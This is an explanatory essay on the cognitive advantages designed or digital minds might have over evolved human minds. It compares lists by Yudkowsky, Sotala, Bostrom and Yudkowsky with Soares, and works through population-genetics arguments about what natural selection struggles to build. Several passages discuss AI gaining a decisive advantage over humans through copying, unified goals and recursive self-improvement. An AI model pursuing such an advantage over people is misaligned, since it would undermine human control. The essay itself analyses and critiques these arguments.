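# Cognitive advantages that designed minds could have over evolved human cognition

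## What is claimed, and who has claimed it

Natural selection built the human mind through a long series of small changes. Several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that such a process is unlikely to have produced the best mind possible, and they have listed ways in which a mind made differently could think better than people do. These range from unsurprising advantages, such as the greater speed of electronic parts, to stranger ones, such as perceiving computer code as directly as people perceive colour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, drew up an early list in a paper he drafted in 2002, and most later discussion covers the same advantages.

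A neuron is a nerve cell that signals with brief electrical pulses, and a synapse is the junction through which one neuron affects another. Engineers build computer chips from transistors, which are microscopic electronic switches. A system works in serial when it takes steps one after another, so that each step can use the result of the last, and in parallel when it takes many steps at once. Much of the argument starts from the contrast between brains, which rely on huge numbers of slow neurons working in parallel, and computer processors, which can run through a very long series of steps quickly.

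The idea of a mind better than the human one is older than the lists of advantages such a mind might have. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could design a still better one. Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points to two later variants. The first, which he traces to Ray Solomonoff in 1985, depends only on speed, with researchers who run on computers building faster computers, moving onto them, and so finishing the next generation sooner. The second comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote in 1994 about what would happen to an economy if minds could be copied. All three writers assume some advantage and consider what would follow from it. John Danaher, who discussed Sotala's paper in a post for IEET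 (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), calls this assumption the "Decisive Advantage Thesis" and observes that Good's argument depends on it. The lists of advantages give reasons for believing the thesis.

### Why "minds-in-general"

Yudkowsky's paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* appeared in print in 2007. Most of it is a theory of how general intelligence is built up in levels, from code or nerve tissue at the bottom, through senses and concepts, to deliberate thought at the top. The list of advantages comes in the last part, where Yudkowsky considers what might happen after somebody builds such an intelligence. He was especially interested in seed AI, his term for a system designed to understand and improve itself.

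The advantages of designed minds were an awkward subject in 2002. After earlier claims of human-level machines had fallen short, Yudkowsky described AI researchers as strongly reluctant to discuss human equivalence, let alone anything beyond it. Evolutionary theorists, by contrast, had learned to distrust any account that treats humans as special or best, so they would not have found it odd to suggest that human cognition has flaws. Yudkowsky adopted their stance. Readers who found it too bold to discuss the advantages of AI could take his list as describing minds-in-general, meaning all possible minds, evolved or designed, with human minds as one special case. Whether a given approach to AI could achieve any of the advantages, and whether it could do so within fifty years, then became a separate question.

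This is a fair way to divide the problem, but the list has less theoretical support than the name suggests, because nobody has a theory of minds-in-general from which to derive the items. Yudkowsky conceded this, writing that two points are not enough to draw a curve and that so far there is only one. He said the advantages of such minds "probably include" his ten items. These are informed guesses, some based on measurable facts about hardware and others on a view of what natural selection cannot easily produce.

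### The lists side by side

Sotala writes about a narrower subject than Yudkowsky, digital minds, which are minds that run as software on a computer. He includes both AI built from scratch and "uploads", which are hypothetical copies of particular human brains. He sorts their advantages into four categories: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and human handicaps. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), five of hardware and five of software, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. Bostrom introduces the list by arguing that humans achieve enormously more than other apes despite fairly minor differences in brain volume and wiring, so the much larger changes that machines allow will probably matter even more.

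Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book that argues against building AI far more capable than humans. A page in its online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, summarizes the possible advantages. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) adds another from the book, that an AI's copies could all work toward the same goal.

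| Kind of advantage | Yudkowsky, 2002 | Sotala, 2012 (category in brackets) | Bostrom, 2014 | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Massive serialism | Serial power (hardware) | Speed of computational elements; internal communication speed | Thought tens of thousands of times faster, or more |
| Size | Adding and absorbing new hardware | Parallel power (hardware) | Number of computational elements | – |
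| Memory | – | Increased memory (hardware) | Storage capacity | – |
| Stamina and motivation | Freedom from evolutionary misoptimizations | Modifiable motivation systems (self-improvement) | Reliability, lifespan, sensors | No need to sleep or eat |
| Freedom from biased reasoning | – | Three families of bias (human handicaps) | – | – |
| New senses and modules | New sensory modalities | New mental modules (self-improvement) | New modules, modalities and algorithms | – |
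| Access to one's own workings | Introspective perception and manipulation | Improving algorithms (self-improvement) | Editability | – |
| Improvement that feeds on itself | Recursive self-enhancement | Recursive self-improvement (self-improvement) | – | – |
| Copying | – | Copyability (co-operation) | Duplicability | Making copies |
| Sharing thoughts and skills | Agglomerativity | Superior communication; transfer of skills (co-operation) | Memory sharing | Trading experiences |
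| Unity of purpose | – | Perfect co-operation (co-operation) | Goal coordination | Copies with one goal |
| Mixing deliberate and automatic thought | Blending-over of the two | – | – | – |
| Operations that suit computers | Hardware with different strengths | – | – | – |
| Better design in general | Everything evolution just didn't think of | – | – | Better quality of cognition |

The items in each row match only roughly. "Misoptimization" is Yudkowsky's word for a trait that helped people reproduce in ancestral conditions but conflicts with their present goals, and his examples concern appetite, exercise and boredom. Sotala's fourth category is similar but covers false beliefs, such as the overconfidence that helps a person win allies. Bostrom has no separate item for the operations that suit computers, but he mentions high-precision components and algorithms written for fast serial hardware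 in passing.

All four lists include speed, the sharing of thoughts or memories, and some form of stamina. Only Yudkowsky's paper has a separate entry for blending deliberate with automatic thought, and only Sotala's has one for biased reasoning. Yudkowsky gave copying no entry in 2002. He thought it possible that no project would ever choose to divide its hardware among more than one AI, because people pool many small minds only because they lack one big one. In 2025 he and Soares put copying near the front of their list.

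Their blanks in the last column mostly reflect brevity. MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's own statement of its case, includes larger working memory and storage, the ease of adding processors, and the ability of an AI to modify itself. The agreement between columns is also weak evidence. Yudkowsky wrote the first list and co-wrote the last, and Sotala, who was a research associate of MIRI at the time, took the idea of new senses directly from Yudkowsky's paper. Because the recurring items come largely from one line of thought shared among these writers, each item needs its own evidence.

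### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"A machine could think faster than a human" can mean that the laws of physics allow such a machine, that a designer could build one, or that one already exists. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

Arguments from physical limits are the easiest to make, because they can ignore engineering. Sotala cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that one kilogram of ordinary matter, filling one litre, could carry out at most 10^40 operations per second. Sotala concludes that, whatever figure one accepts for the brain, nobody can safely assume it is near that limit. The 2025 supplement similarly uses the switching speed of transistors to derive a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human, but adds that the calculation does not predict how many transistor operations a full simulation of a neuron would take. These arguments concern what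 is possible. But the same page also calls the likely advantages of AIs "anything but small", a claim that depends on what people can build.

Most of the uncertainty concerns the second claim, about design. Sotala says six of his advantages depend to some degree on minds being easy to understand and modify: greater parallel power, freedom from bias, new modules, perfect co-operation, better communication and the transfer of skills. Designers may get far if a compact theory can describe the core of intelligence, as one does for gravity, but improvement may be slow and difficult if that core is a collection of special tricks. Sotala calls the extent to which anyone could realize the advantages "an open question". MIRI's own view that developers grow today's AI systems, and do not design them in any detail, complicates the claim.

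The claim about existing systems is the one that people can check. If a system has an advantage today, that advantage is possible and somebody managed to build it, which settles the other two claims. Those two claims don't establish that any existing system has the advantage. It is also easy to infer too much about future AI from existing systems. MIRI points out that current systems already write prose and code orders of magnitude faster than any human, and argues that there is no reason for this advantage to vanish once AI can do everything the smartest humans can. Yudkowsky was more careful in 2002. He granted that ordinary programs never get bored, do not lose their place in a long task and run through simple steps very quickly, but warned that these advantages would "not necessarily carry over to real AI". He wrote that a real AI is no more a computer program than a human is a cell,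 and that what matters about it happens at a much higher level of organization.

The older warning still seems logically right, though it applies more strongly to some items than to others. A system that writes good prose quickly is already fast at the level that matters. But a computer with many memory chips does not necessarily have a large working memory (the set of items a mind can hold and manipulate at once), and Bostrom himself calls the direct comparison misleading.

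### What counts as an advantage

Sotala starts from a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He then widens it to optimization power, a term he takes from Yudkowsky and others for an agent's general ability to achieve its goals by whatever means. Intelligence contributes to optimization power, but so do allies, resources and the ability to get more of them. He counts a factor as an advantage if it may lead digital minds to accumulate more optimization power than humans, and as a disadvantage if it may lead them to accumulate less.

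This makes the test practical, but it also counts advantages that have little to do with thinking well. A mind that rents a thousand more computers and runs copies of itself on them has gained optimization power even if no copy thinks better than the original. Copying is closer to having a large staff than to a cognitive advantage in the ordinary sense, such as speed, memory or freedom from bias.

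The definition also allows an advantage to become a disadvantage. Hanson argued that people would keep copying digital workers until the wage a copy could earn fell to the cost of running its hardware. Each copy would then be poor, but the copies would be rich as a group and could use that wealth only if they co-operated. Sotala notes that if uploads are no better at co-operating than the people they came from, being easy to copy could be a disadvantage for them.

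In *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, another page of their supplement, the 2025 authors similarly argue that what matters is whether machines become able to predict and steer the world, whatever one thinks about consciousness or a vital spark. They add that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, and cite the Spanish conquistadors to show how far a relatively small edge can go. Since the two sides' brains did not differ significantly, as the authors acknowledge, the example shows the value of better technology and planning more than the value of a better mind.

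In a post for IEET, Danaher finds Sotala's list a reasonably powerful case that digital minds would have advantages, but he thinks the links from there to Good's runaway improvement, or to human extinction, are still "a little sketchy". Somebody would have to show that the advantages are the kind that could lead to those outcomes. Being tireless, for example, does not by itself make a mind good at designing minds.

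### Compared with whom

How large an advantage looks depends on which humans the AI is compared with, and the lists are inconsistent about this. Most of Yudkowsky's items concern a single human brain, though he assumes that programmers can use compilers (programs that translate code into a form a machine can run). Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) instead define an intelligence explosion by whether it produces systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". An AI could outperform every individual at every task and still fall well short of that standard.

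Tools close part of the gap between humans and designed minds. MIRI cites mental arithmetic as a scientific ability at which humans are very far from optimal. That is true, but it hardly hinders a scientist with a calculator. Notebooks and search engines similarly compensate for the limits of human memory. The remaining difference is how closely the tool is connected to the thinking. Yudkowsky illustrates this by imagining the chess champion Garry Kasparov writing search programs that feed directly into his intuitive perception of the board, which differs from consulting a chess engine and reading its answer.

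A lone, untaught human is also arguably the wrong baseline. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on AI's path to dominance, criticizes AI researchers for neglecting Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), which credits much of human achievement to culture built up over generations. If Henrich is right, comparing brains with chips leaves out a large part of what makes humans capable.

Organisations are the hardest competitor for designed minds to surpass. The AI researcher Joscha Bach argued in 2010 that corporations, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AI would strengthen them without making them different in kind. Sotala replies that adding people lets an organisation do more work in parallel but does not speed up steps that must happen in sequence. Peer review can correct some biases, but groupthink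 introduces others. Organisations also become less efficient as they grow, and small interest groups inside them can hijack their goals. Sotala goes too far in saying that organisations have none of the co-operative advantages of digital minds. Firms cannot copy their best engineer, but they do pass on skills, slowly and incompletely, through training and manuals.

Yudkowsky argued that numbers are a poor substitute for individual ability. He wrote that six humans have a fair advantage over one human, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. The comparison is a good argument about numbers alone but a weaker one about organisations, because six chimpanzees have no writing or institutions and almost no division of labour, while a university has all three.

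## What natural selection cannot easily build

Yudkowsky's list includes a catch-all entry, "everything evolution just didn't think of". He expects that natural selection missed good designs because of the way it works, and several of his other entries depend on the same expectation. The reasoning comes from population genetics, the mathematics of how gene variants spread, so readers can check much of it with numbers.

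### Design without foresight

An engineer improving a pump can think about how pumps work, change several parts so that they fit each other, and test each part before assembling the whole. Natural selection is a much cruder form of trial and error. Copying errors, called mutations, change an organism's DNA at random, and variants whose carriers leave more offspring become more common. Yudkowsky describes this as design-and-test with the intelligence set to zero. Because an organism survives or dies as a unit, a good variant of one gene can disappear because its carrier had a bad variant of another. Selection also reflects only past conditions, so a change gains no advantage from the value it would have in combination with a later change.

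He adds that selection is more capable than a picture of random changes to single DNA letters suggests, although it still involves no planning. Some genes control the building of whole structures, so a small mutation in one of them can produce a large and orderly change in the body. Tissues that wire or repair themselves also adjust to changes elsewhere, so a longer leg doesn't need separate mutations for longer nerves and blood vessels.

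Yudkowsky illustrates the constraint with a simplified eye that needs five independent genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If 20 per cent of the population carried each gene, only 1 in 3,125 (0.2⁵) would inherit all five. Selection could hardly favour any of these genes for its role in the eye, because nearly everyone who carried one would lack some of the others. If 99 per cent carried each gene, about 95 per cent would have complete eyes. Yudkowsky concludes that complicated adaptations must be nearly universal within a species, and that a new part can spread only once the parts it depends on are common.

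Selection therefore needs a path of small changes from the old design to the new one, none of them selected against. Eyes had such a path. *A Pessimistic Estimate of the Time Required for an Eye to Evolve* (Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger, 1994) models the change from a flat light-sensitive patch to an eye with a lens as 1,829 steps of 1 per cent, each of which improves vision. It estimates that the whole series would take fewer than 400,000 generations. The eye therefore illustrates why selection needs a path, but it isn't an example of something selection can't build. The case for designed minds depends on improvements that have no such path, or whose early steps bring no benefit.

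A designer can take steps that bring no immediate benefit. Yudkowsky points out that human planners can introduce several new components as one coordinated upgrade, and can make a change now because it will suit another they intend to make later.

### Two changes that help only together

In a simultaneous dependency, several changes help together but are useless or harmful apart. Such cases are common in biology because one gene often does several jobs. *Assessing constraints on the path of regulatory sequence evolution* describes how a mutation in the DNA that controls a gene may improve the gene's activity in one tissue while disturbing it in another. A second mutation may cancel the damage, but it has to arrive before selection removes the first. Biologists call this crossing a fitness valley, because the population must pass through lower fitness to reach higher fitness.

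We can estimate how long this takes in a population of N individuals, each with a single copy of every gene. Each site in the DNA mutates with probability u per generation. Two sites lie so close together that offspring always inherit them as a block. A change at either site alone lowers the number of offspring by a fraction s, while both changes together raise it by a fraction b.

- About 2Nu new carriers of a single change appear in each generation.
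- Each new line of carriers is slowly dying out, and contains about 1/s individuals in total before it disappears. At any moment, then, there are on average 2Nu/s carriers of one change.
- The missing change arises in each of them with probability u, which gives 2Nu²/s carriers of both changes per generation.
- Most of these still die out by bad luck, because even a useful variant starts in one individual. The fraction that goes on to spread through the population is about 2b.

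Multiplying these together gives a rate of 4Nu²b/s per generation. *Deterministic and stochastic regimes of asexual evolution on rugged fitness landscapes* presents a formula of the same form, which Iwasa and colleagues derived in 2004. For comparison, a single change that helps by itself arises Nu times per generation and spreads with probability 2b, so its rate is 2Nub.

In a population of 10,000, with a mutation rate of 1 in 100 million and a cost and a benefit of 1 per cent each, the single helpful change takes about 500,000 generations to arise and start spreading. At 25 years per generation, that is 12.5 million years. The pair takes about 250 billion generations, or roughly 6 trillion years, while the universe is less than 14 billion years old. The pair's rate equals the single change's rate multiplied by 2u/s, where u is the mutation rate and s is the cost. This factor does not depend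 on the size of the population or on how useful the pair is.

Yudkowsky wrote that evolution can make a thousand separate optimizations far more easily than two changes that are harmful separately but helpful together. These numbers support his claim. A thousand helpful changes would take 500 million generations if they had to arise one after another, and in practice many could spread at the same time.

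The calculation assumes a constant population size, small effects, and exactly one useful change at each site. It also assumes that the harmful changes reduce fitness enough to keep either of them from spreading through the whole population by chance. Relaxing these assumptions can change the answer enormously.

| Case | Approximate wait, in generations |
|---|---|
| One helpful change, population 10,000 | 500,000 |
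| Pair, each change harmless alone, population 10,000 | 50 million |
| Pair, each change costs 1 per cent alone, population 10,000 | 250 billion |
| Pair, each change costs 1 per cent alone, population 100 million | 25 million |

If the intermediate step does not reduce fitness, it can become universal by chance, and the population then needs only the second change, as with any single improvement. *Crossing a fitness valley as a metastable transition* (2018) notes that many models assume this sequential route, especially for small populations and for intermediates that do little or no harm. In a large population, the second change can arise while carriers of the first are still rare, which is called stochastic tunnelling. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) describes both routes and the conditions between them. According to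 *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism*, non-genetic differences in fitness that last several generations can also help, because they weaken selection against the harmful intermediate.

*The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (2014) compares valley crossing with taking whichever change helps at once. It finds that populations of intermediate size are more likely than large or small ones to take the immediate gain, even when it leads to a dead end.

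In sexual populations, recombination, the shuffling of DNA between two parents, can bring together changes that arose in different individuals. But it can also separate them when a carrier of both mates with an ordinary member of the population. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, found that a little recombination can shorten the wait for both changes by up to several orders of magnitude. Recombination becomes a hindrance once its rate between the two sites exceeds roughly the advantage of having both changes. When recombination is frequent and either change alone is harmful, a large population may in effect never acquire the pair. Recombination would hardly help in the worked example with 10,000 individuals, because on average only 0.02 carriers of a single change exist at any time, so there is almost never anything to combine.

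How exact the change has to be may matter more than anything else. *Waiting for regulatory sequences to appear* (Durrett and Schmidt, 2007) calculates how long a population would wait for a particular eight-letter stretch of DNA that forms a site where a gene-controlling protein can attach. If the existing DNA has no close match and all eight letters must be right, the average wait is 650 million years. If seven correct letters are enough, as they often are in real cells, the wait falls to about 60,000 years. *Waiting for two mutations* (Durrett and Schmidt, 2008) examines a pair of changes in which the first disables one such site and the second creates another. It estimates a wait of a few million years for fruit flies but more than 100 million for humans, whose breeding populations have been much smaller.

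Yudkowsky's claim that coordinated change is routine for human planners but "impossible" for evolution is therefore too strong for fruit flies, though closer to the truth for large animals with small populations, including humanity's ancestors. These waiting times are also for a specific pair of changes chosen in advance, whereas a species can benefit from any useful pair. If a million different pairs would each have helped, the wait for the first would fall from 250 billion generations to 250,000. Nobody knows how many pairs would be useful in a brain. The calculation gives good reason to think that any particular coordinated improvement is missing from the human mind, but it doesn't show that the mind has none, or how much the missing ones would be worth.

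### The genetic code as a test case

Yudkowsky's example of a simultaneous dependency is the genetic code. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, called codons. The code assigns each of the 64 codons to one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, or to a stop signal, so most amino acids have several codons. Yudkowsky called this inefficient and asked why no spare codon had evolved to encode a new amino acid, which would widen the range of possible proteins. He answered that redefining a codon would disrupt almost everything that depends on it unless millions of other changes happened at the same time.

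The example is weaker than it looks, because evolution has added amino acids. Human cells make about 25 proteins containing selenocysteine, a 21st amino acid. They insert it at a codon that normally means "stop", but only where a special structure in the gene's RNA copy marks the exception, so other genes need no adjustment. Some lineages have also changed what a codon means throughout their genomes. Human mitochondria, the energy-producing bodies inside cells, have their own small genome and read one of the usual stop codons as the amino acid tryptophan. Some yeasts use a codon for serine that nearly all other organisms use for leucine.

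One proposed explanation for these variants is that biased mutation first removes a codon from use, and its meaning can then change without harming any protein. This is much easier in human mitochondria, which have only 13 protein-coding genes, than in a genome with thousands.

The claim that the genetic code is inefficient is also doubtful. In *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million* (1998), Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the natural code with a million random alternatives, scoring each by how much typical errors would alter the chemical character of the amino acids. When they took account of which errors are most common, only one alternative did better, so the natural code is very good at resisting errors but not the best possible. Spare codons contribute to this protection, since many errors in the third letter leave the amino acid unchanged. Giving those codons to new amino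 acids would add variety but make damaging errors more common.

Engineers have since made the kind of coordinated change that Yudkowsky had in mind. In 2019 Jason Chin's group at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, announced Syn61, a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that uses only 61 codons. The group had replaced more than 18,000 codons with synonyms across a genome of four million letters. Its 2025 successor, Syn57, uses 57 codons and required more than 100,000 replacements. The freed codons can encode amino acids that no natural organism uses. Both strains, however, grow more slowly than the bacteria they came from, and the researchers used rounds of random mutation and selection to make a later version of Syn61 grow faster.

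The team's method shows where Yudkowsky's diagnosis went wrong. Swapping one codon for a synonym usually does little or no harm, and the team replaced the genome a stretch at a time, with living bacteria at each stage. An incremental path therefore existed, at least roughly. But thousands of swaps bring no benefit until the last copy of a codon is gone, so selection has no tendency to make them. Yudkowsky allowed for this elsewhere in his paper, where he wrote that evolution will not follow an incremental path unless it "happens to be adaptive for other reasons". A designer has an advantage here because it can do the work now for a benefit that comes only at the end.

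### How much selection can do in a generation

Selection is also slow even where a good path exists, because only so many individuals can die or fail to breed in each generation. If two parents have 16 children and two survive to breed, selection has kept one child in eight, which supplies three bits of information (each bit halves the possibilities). In 1995 Robert Worden, whom Yudkowsky cites, argued that this limits how fast a whole species can gain useful design. His limit, which all traits under selection share, is the base-2 logarithm of half the number of offspring per pair, or at most a few bits per generation for most mammals.

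Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, a postscript to the original paper, counts the information in an organism's traits, not its DNA. If half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and eventually all have blue, the species has gained one bit. He also gives the example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and gives a 20 per cent advantage. The right combination would almost never appear by chance all at once, so he assumes ten stages of four bits, each giving a 2 per cent advantage. Each stage needs about 130 generations to reach half the population, so the whole organ takes about 1,300 generations. That is 0.03 bits per generation, well below his proposed limit, though the estimate excludes the time needed for the new variants to arise.

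The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. He modelled a genome of G sites, each either good or bad, and defined fitness as the number of good sites. In a random population, this number varies between individuals by roughly √G. Removing the less fit half raises the average by a similar amount, and recombination then restores the variation. A sexual population can therefore gain about √G bits per generation, or 10,000 bits for a genome of 100 million, while an asexual population gains about one.

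Worden replies that real fitness does not add up in this way. A chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme fails, and a brain circuit whose cells connect to the wrong targets doesn't work at all. He also objects that MacKay never properly defined the information he was counting. The objection about fitness is convincing for complex organs, whose parts depend on each other, but less convincing for height and the many other traits that thousands of genes each affect slightly, where adding up small effects is a reasonable approximation.

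Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit, which grows with population size and also depends on how much fitness varies within the population. In a large population, the limit can be far above a few bits, but it is only an upper bound, and real species may gain information more slowly. They also found that selection accumulates information most efficiently when it acts weakly on many sites at once, as it does on the kind of traits that MacKay's model suits.

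Such calculations can be fragile. Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* combined one bit of selection per generation with the mammalian mutation rate and concluded that the meaningful part of the human genome must fit into 25 megabytes. His own simulation gave a different result, and he advised readers not to cite the calculation. According to a later summary of the discussion, his likely mistake was to assume that one death removes one harmful mutation. The individuals who die tend to carry more harmful mutations than average, so one death can remove several.

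The dispute matters less to the argument about minds than it may seem, because Yudkowsky's claim concerns new machinery with interdependent parts, for which Worden's slow rate is most plausible. Selection can adjust many traits of small effect fairly quickly. Yudkowsky thinks the time since modern humans appeared was enough to select among "quantitative tendencies" but hardly enough to build a complex adaptation.

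### Why recent faculties should be less refined

If refinement takes many generations, old faculties should be better made than new ones. Vision has had hundreds of millions of years to improve, while deliberate reasoning, on Yudkowsky's account, evolved last. Deliberation evolved on top of perception and memory and had to suit them, he argues, but they mostly evolved before it existed and may therefore serve it badly. This would help explain why people cannot inspect or adjust much of what their brains are doing.

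Worden roughly estimates that humans share 99 per cent of their brain design with other primates. He bases this on time: animal brains have been evolving for more than 500 million years, while the rapid growth of the human brain took about two million, less than 1 per cent of that. He infers that the larger human brain has more circuits but few new kinds. He equates the two million years with 10,000 generations, which would make each generation 200 years long. At 25 years each, there would be 80,000 generations, still a tiny fraction of the total. The comparison depends little on the disputed speed limit on evolution, since a faster rate would also apply to the older period, but it would fail if selection on human brains had been unusually intense.

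Worden also rejects the view of Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues (2014) that the key capacity for language arose in a single recent step. Assuming that the step needed 24 bits of new design and that the breeding population was about 10,000 people, he calculates a probability of about 1 in 2,000. But that is the probability for a single generation. Over several thousand generations, on the same assumptions, the step would be more likely than not to occur. A small, lucky change could therefore have had a large effect, and how recently a faculty arose doesn't show how much new design it required.

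Yudkowsky gave *Homo sapiens sapiens* an age of 50,000 to 100,000 years, which is too low for the species as a whole. In 2017 Jean-Jacques Hublin and colleagues described fossils of early members of the species, about 300,000 years old, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. The skulls were longer and lower than those of people today, and the modern rounded shape came later, so Yudkowsky's figure is closer to the age of the fully modern form. The correction changes little, because 300,000 years is about 12,000 generations, and a population of 10,000 would need 500,000 generations on average for one specified helpful mutation.

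Selection is much faster when it acts on variants that already exist, or on a trait that many different mutations can produce. The ability to digest milk as an adult spread in several populations within the last 10,000 years, through different single-letter changes near the same gene. Population growth has also shortened the wait for new mutations, because with eight billion people alive, nearly every survivable single-letter mutation arises many times in each generation. But a variant with a 1 per cent advantage still needs more than 2,000 generations to spread from one person through a population of that size.

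A more serious objection is that deliberation may be older than Yudkowsky assumed. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006) found in *Apes Save Tools for Future Use* that bonobos and orangutans would choose a suitable tool and keep it for hours until they could use it. This kind of planning may go back to the common ancestor of the great apes, more than ten million years ago. The recency argument is stronger for abilities that depend on writing, formal logic or programming, because no brain has had time to evolve specialized machinery for them.

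### Tinkering and kluges

The best-known statement of the general idea is the biologist François Jacob's *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977). Jacob argued that evolution is more like a tinkerer who makes something workable from whatever is lying around than an engineer who works from a plan with materials chosen for the job. The lungs of land animals, for example, developed from part of the gut of a fish. Jacob thought the human brain evolved in the same way, and compared adding the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, to fitting a jet engine to an old horse cart.

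In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen (2020) point out that all vertebrates have the same basic brain regions, which evolution has modified over time. Modern neuroscience does not support the picture of a new brain on top of an unchanged old one. If the older parts kept changing as newer abilities developed, they may be better adapted to deliberation than Jacob or Yudkowsky supposed. Yudkowsky's line that evolution "never refactors its code" is also too strong, because when a gene is accidentally duplicated, one copy can keep doing the old job while the other takes on a new one. This is a limited way of reorganizing a system without stopping it.

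The psychologist Gary Marcus applied Jacob's idea to the mind in *Kluge* (2008), whose title is an engineers' word for a clumsy fix that works. He argues that human memory, belief, choice and language all show signs of improvisation. He explains how this happens with a story from the neuroscientist John Allman about a power station that could never shut down for a complete refit. Its operators kept adding new control systems to the old ones until several generations of technology were running side by side. A species can't stop for a refit either, because every generation has to survive with the body and brain it has.

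Adaptationists, who look first for a trait's function, object that a feature can look clumsy only because nobody has understood what it does. The vertebrate retina is often cited as bad design because its nerve fibres lie in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit the eye. In *Is Our Retina Really Upside Down?* (2022), Tom Baden and Dan-Eric Nilsson argue that this arrangement saves space, which matters especially in small eyes. The blind spot is still a defect, but turning the retina around to remove it might do more harm than good.

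Yudkowsky took this objection seriously, writing that "in practice the adaptationists usually win" and that anyone tidying up the human design should worry about leaving out something important. His example was the brain machinery for recognizing faces, which looks like a specialized social tool but may also support other kinds of fine visual expertise. To show that a feature of the mind is a kluge, a critic needs to describe an alternative that would do the same job without a larger disadvantage elsewhere. Marcus's comparisons with computer memory meet only part of that standard, because a computer that finds every item by its address doesn't have to decide which memories matter now.

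## Arguments that human cognition is already near a limit

Natural selection has been working on nervous systems for more than 500 million years and has produced brains that nobody fully understands. So although its slowness and lack of foresight suggest that the human mind has room for improvement, anyone who proposes a better mind should be able to explain why selection didn't produce it already.

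### Why has it not already evolved?

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned this demand into a test for proposals to improve healthy people with drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Their "evolutionary optimality challenge" is to explain why, if the change would be an enhancement, humans have not already evolved that way. A proposal without a good explanation deserves suspicion because the change may have an unnoticed drawback. In 1999, for example, Joe Tsien's group at Princeton gave mice extra copies of a gene involved in memory, and they learned faster than normal mice. In later experiments, they were also more sensitive to some kinds of pain.

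Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of answer that can meet the challenge. One is "changed tradeoffs", where a trait suited ancestral conditions but doesn't suit modern ones. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, so a more active brain was a risk when food was scarce. The birth canal limited the size of a baby's head, and a longer childhood would have given the brain more time to grow but was dangerous. Plentiful food, caesarean sections and safer childhoods have relaxed these limits. A drug that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy would therefore meet the challenge. So would one that improved concentration, because people absorbed in a task used to risk missing a predator.

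"Value discordance" means that people want something other than what selection favours. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is mathematical ability, which people may value for its own sake even if it doesn't help them reproduce. Using value discordance to explain why evolution hasn't already produced an enhancement requires a plausible account of how the enhancement would reduce reproduction. For example, people absorbed in mathematics might have fewer children and not regard that as a loss. If no such account can be found, the actual drawback could be a serious medical side effect.

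The remaining answer, "evolutionary restrictions", covers things that selection could not do, or has not had time to do. It could not have added silicon chips to the brain, because DNA codes for proteins that work in watery cells. It can also preserve a harmful gene variant that has benefits. One variant of the gene APOE, for example, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but may protect cognitive development in childhood. Selection is also slow, because even a useful variant needs many generations to spread.

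For some popular cognitive enhancements, it is unclear why evolution hasn't already produced the same benefit. Caffeine and modafinil keep people awake, but cutting sleep may do harm, even to well-fed people, because sleep does more than save energy and biologists understand its other functions poorly. Bostrom and Sandberg also warn against relying too readily on evolution's limits as an explanation. Evolution could not make a chip, but if it could have produced the same mental ability with nerve tissue, we would still need to know why it didn't.

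### The Algernon argument

*The Algernon Argument*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, applies similar reasoning to intelligence. Its name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation temporarily makes a mouse, and then a man, brilliant. Gwern builds on a principle that Yudkowsky had stated earlier: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." If a single chemical could make people much cleverer without drawbacks, a mutation that made the body produce more of it should have spread long ago. Gwern uses this to explain why most drugs and supplements taken to increase intelligence have disappointing results.

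The principle's wording allows three exceptions. A change may need many coordinated parts, and so not be simple. It may be too small for selection to have acted on. Or it may benefit people while reducing the number of children they have. The principle also doesn't imply that the average person is at the limit, since people differ in ability partly for genetic reasons, and some of the differences probably come from mildly harmful mutations that selection hasn't yet removed.

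Yudkowsky held this view while also listing the ways in which other minds could surpass human ones, and the two positions are consistent. Selection should have left few simple improvements unused, but it tends to miss improvements that need several changes at once, and a designer might still find those.

### From altered brains to new minds

Bostrom and Sandberg wrote about changing living people, which explains much of their caution. The parts of a brain depend on each other in ways that nobody has fully traced, so changing one part can damage others. Someone who builds a new mind may build one that works badly, but does not risk damaging one that already works.

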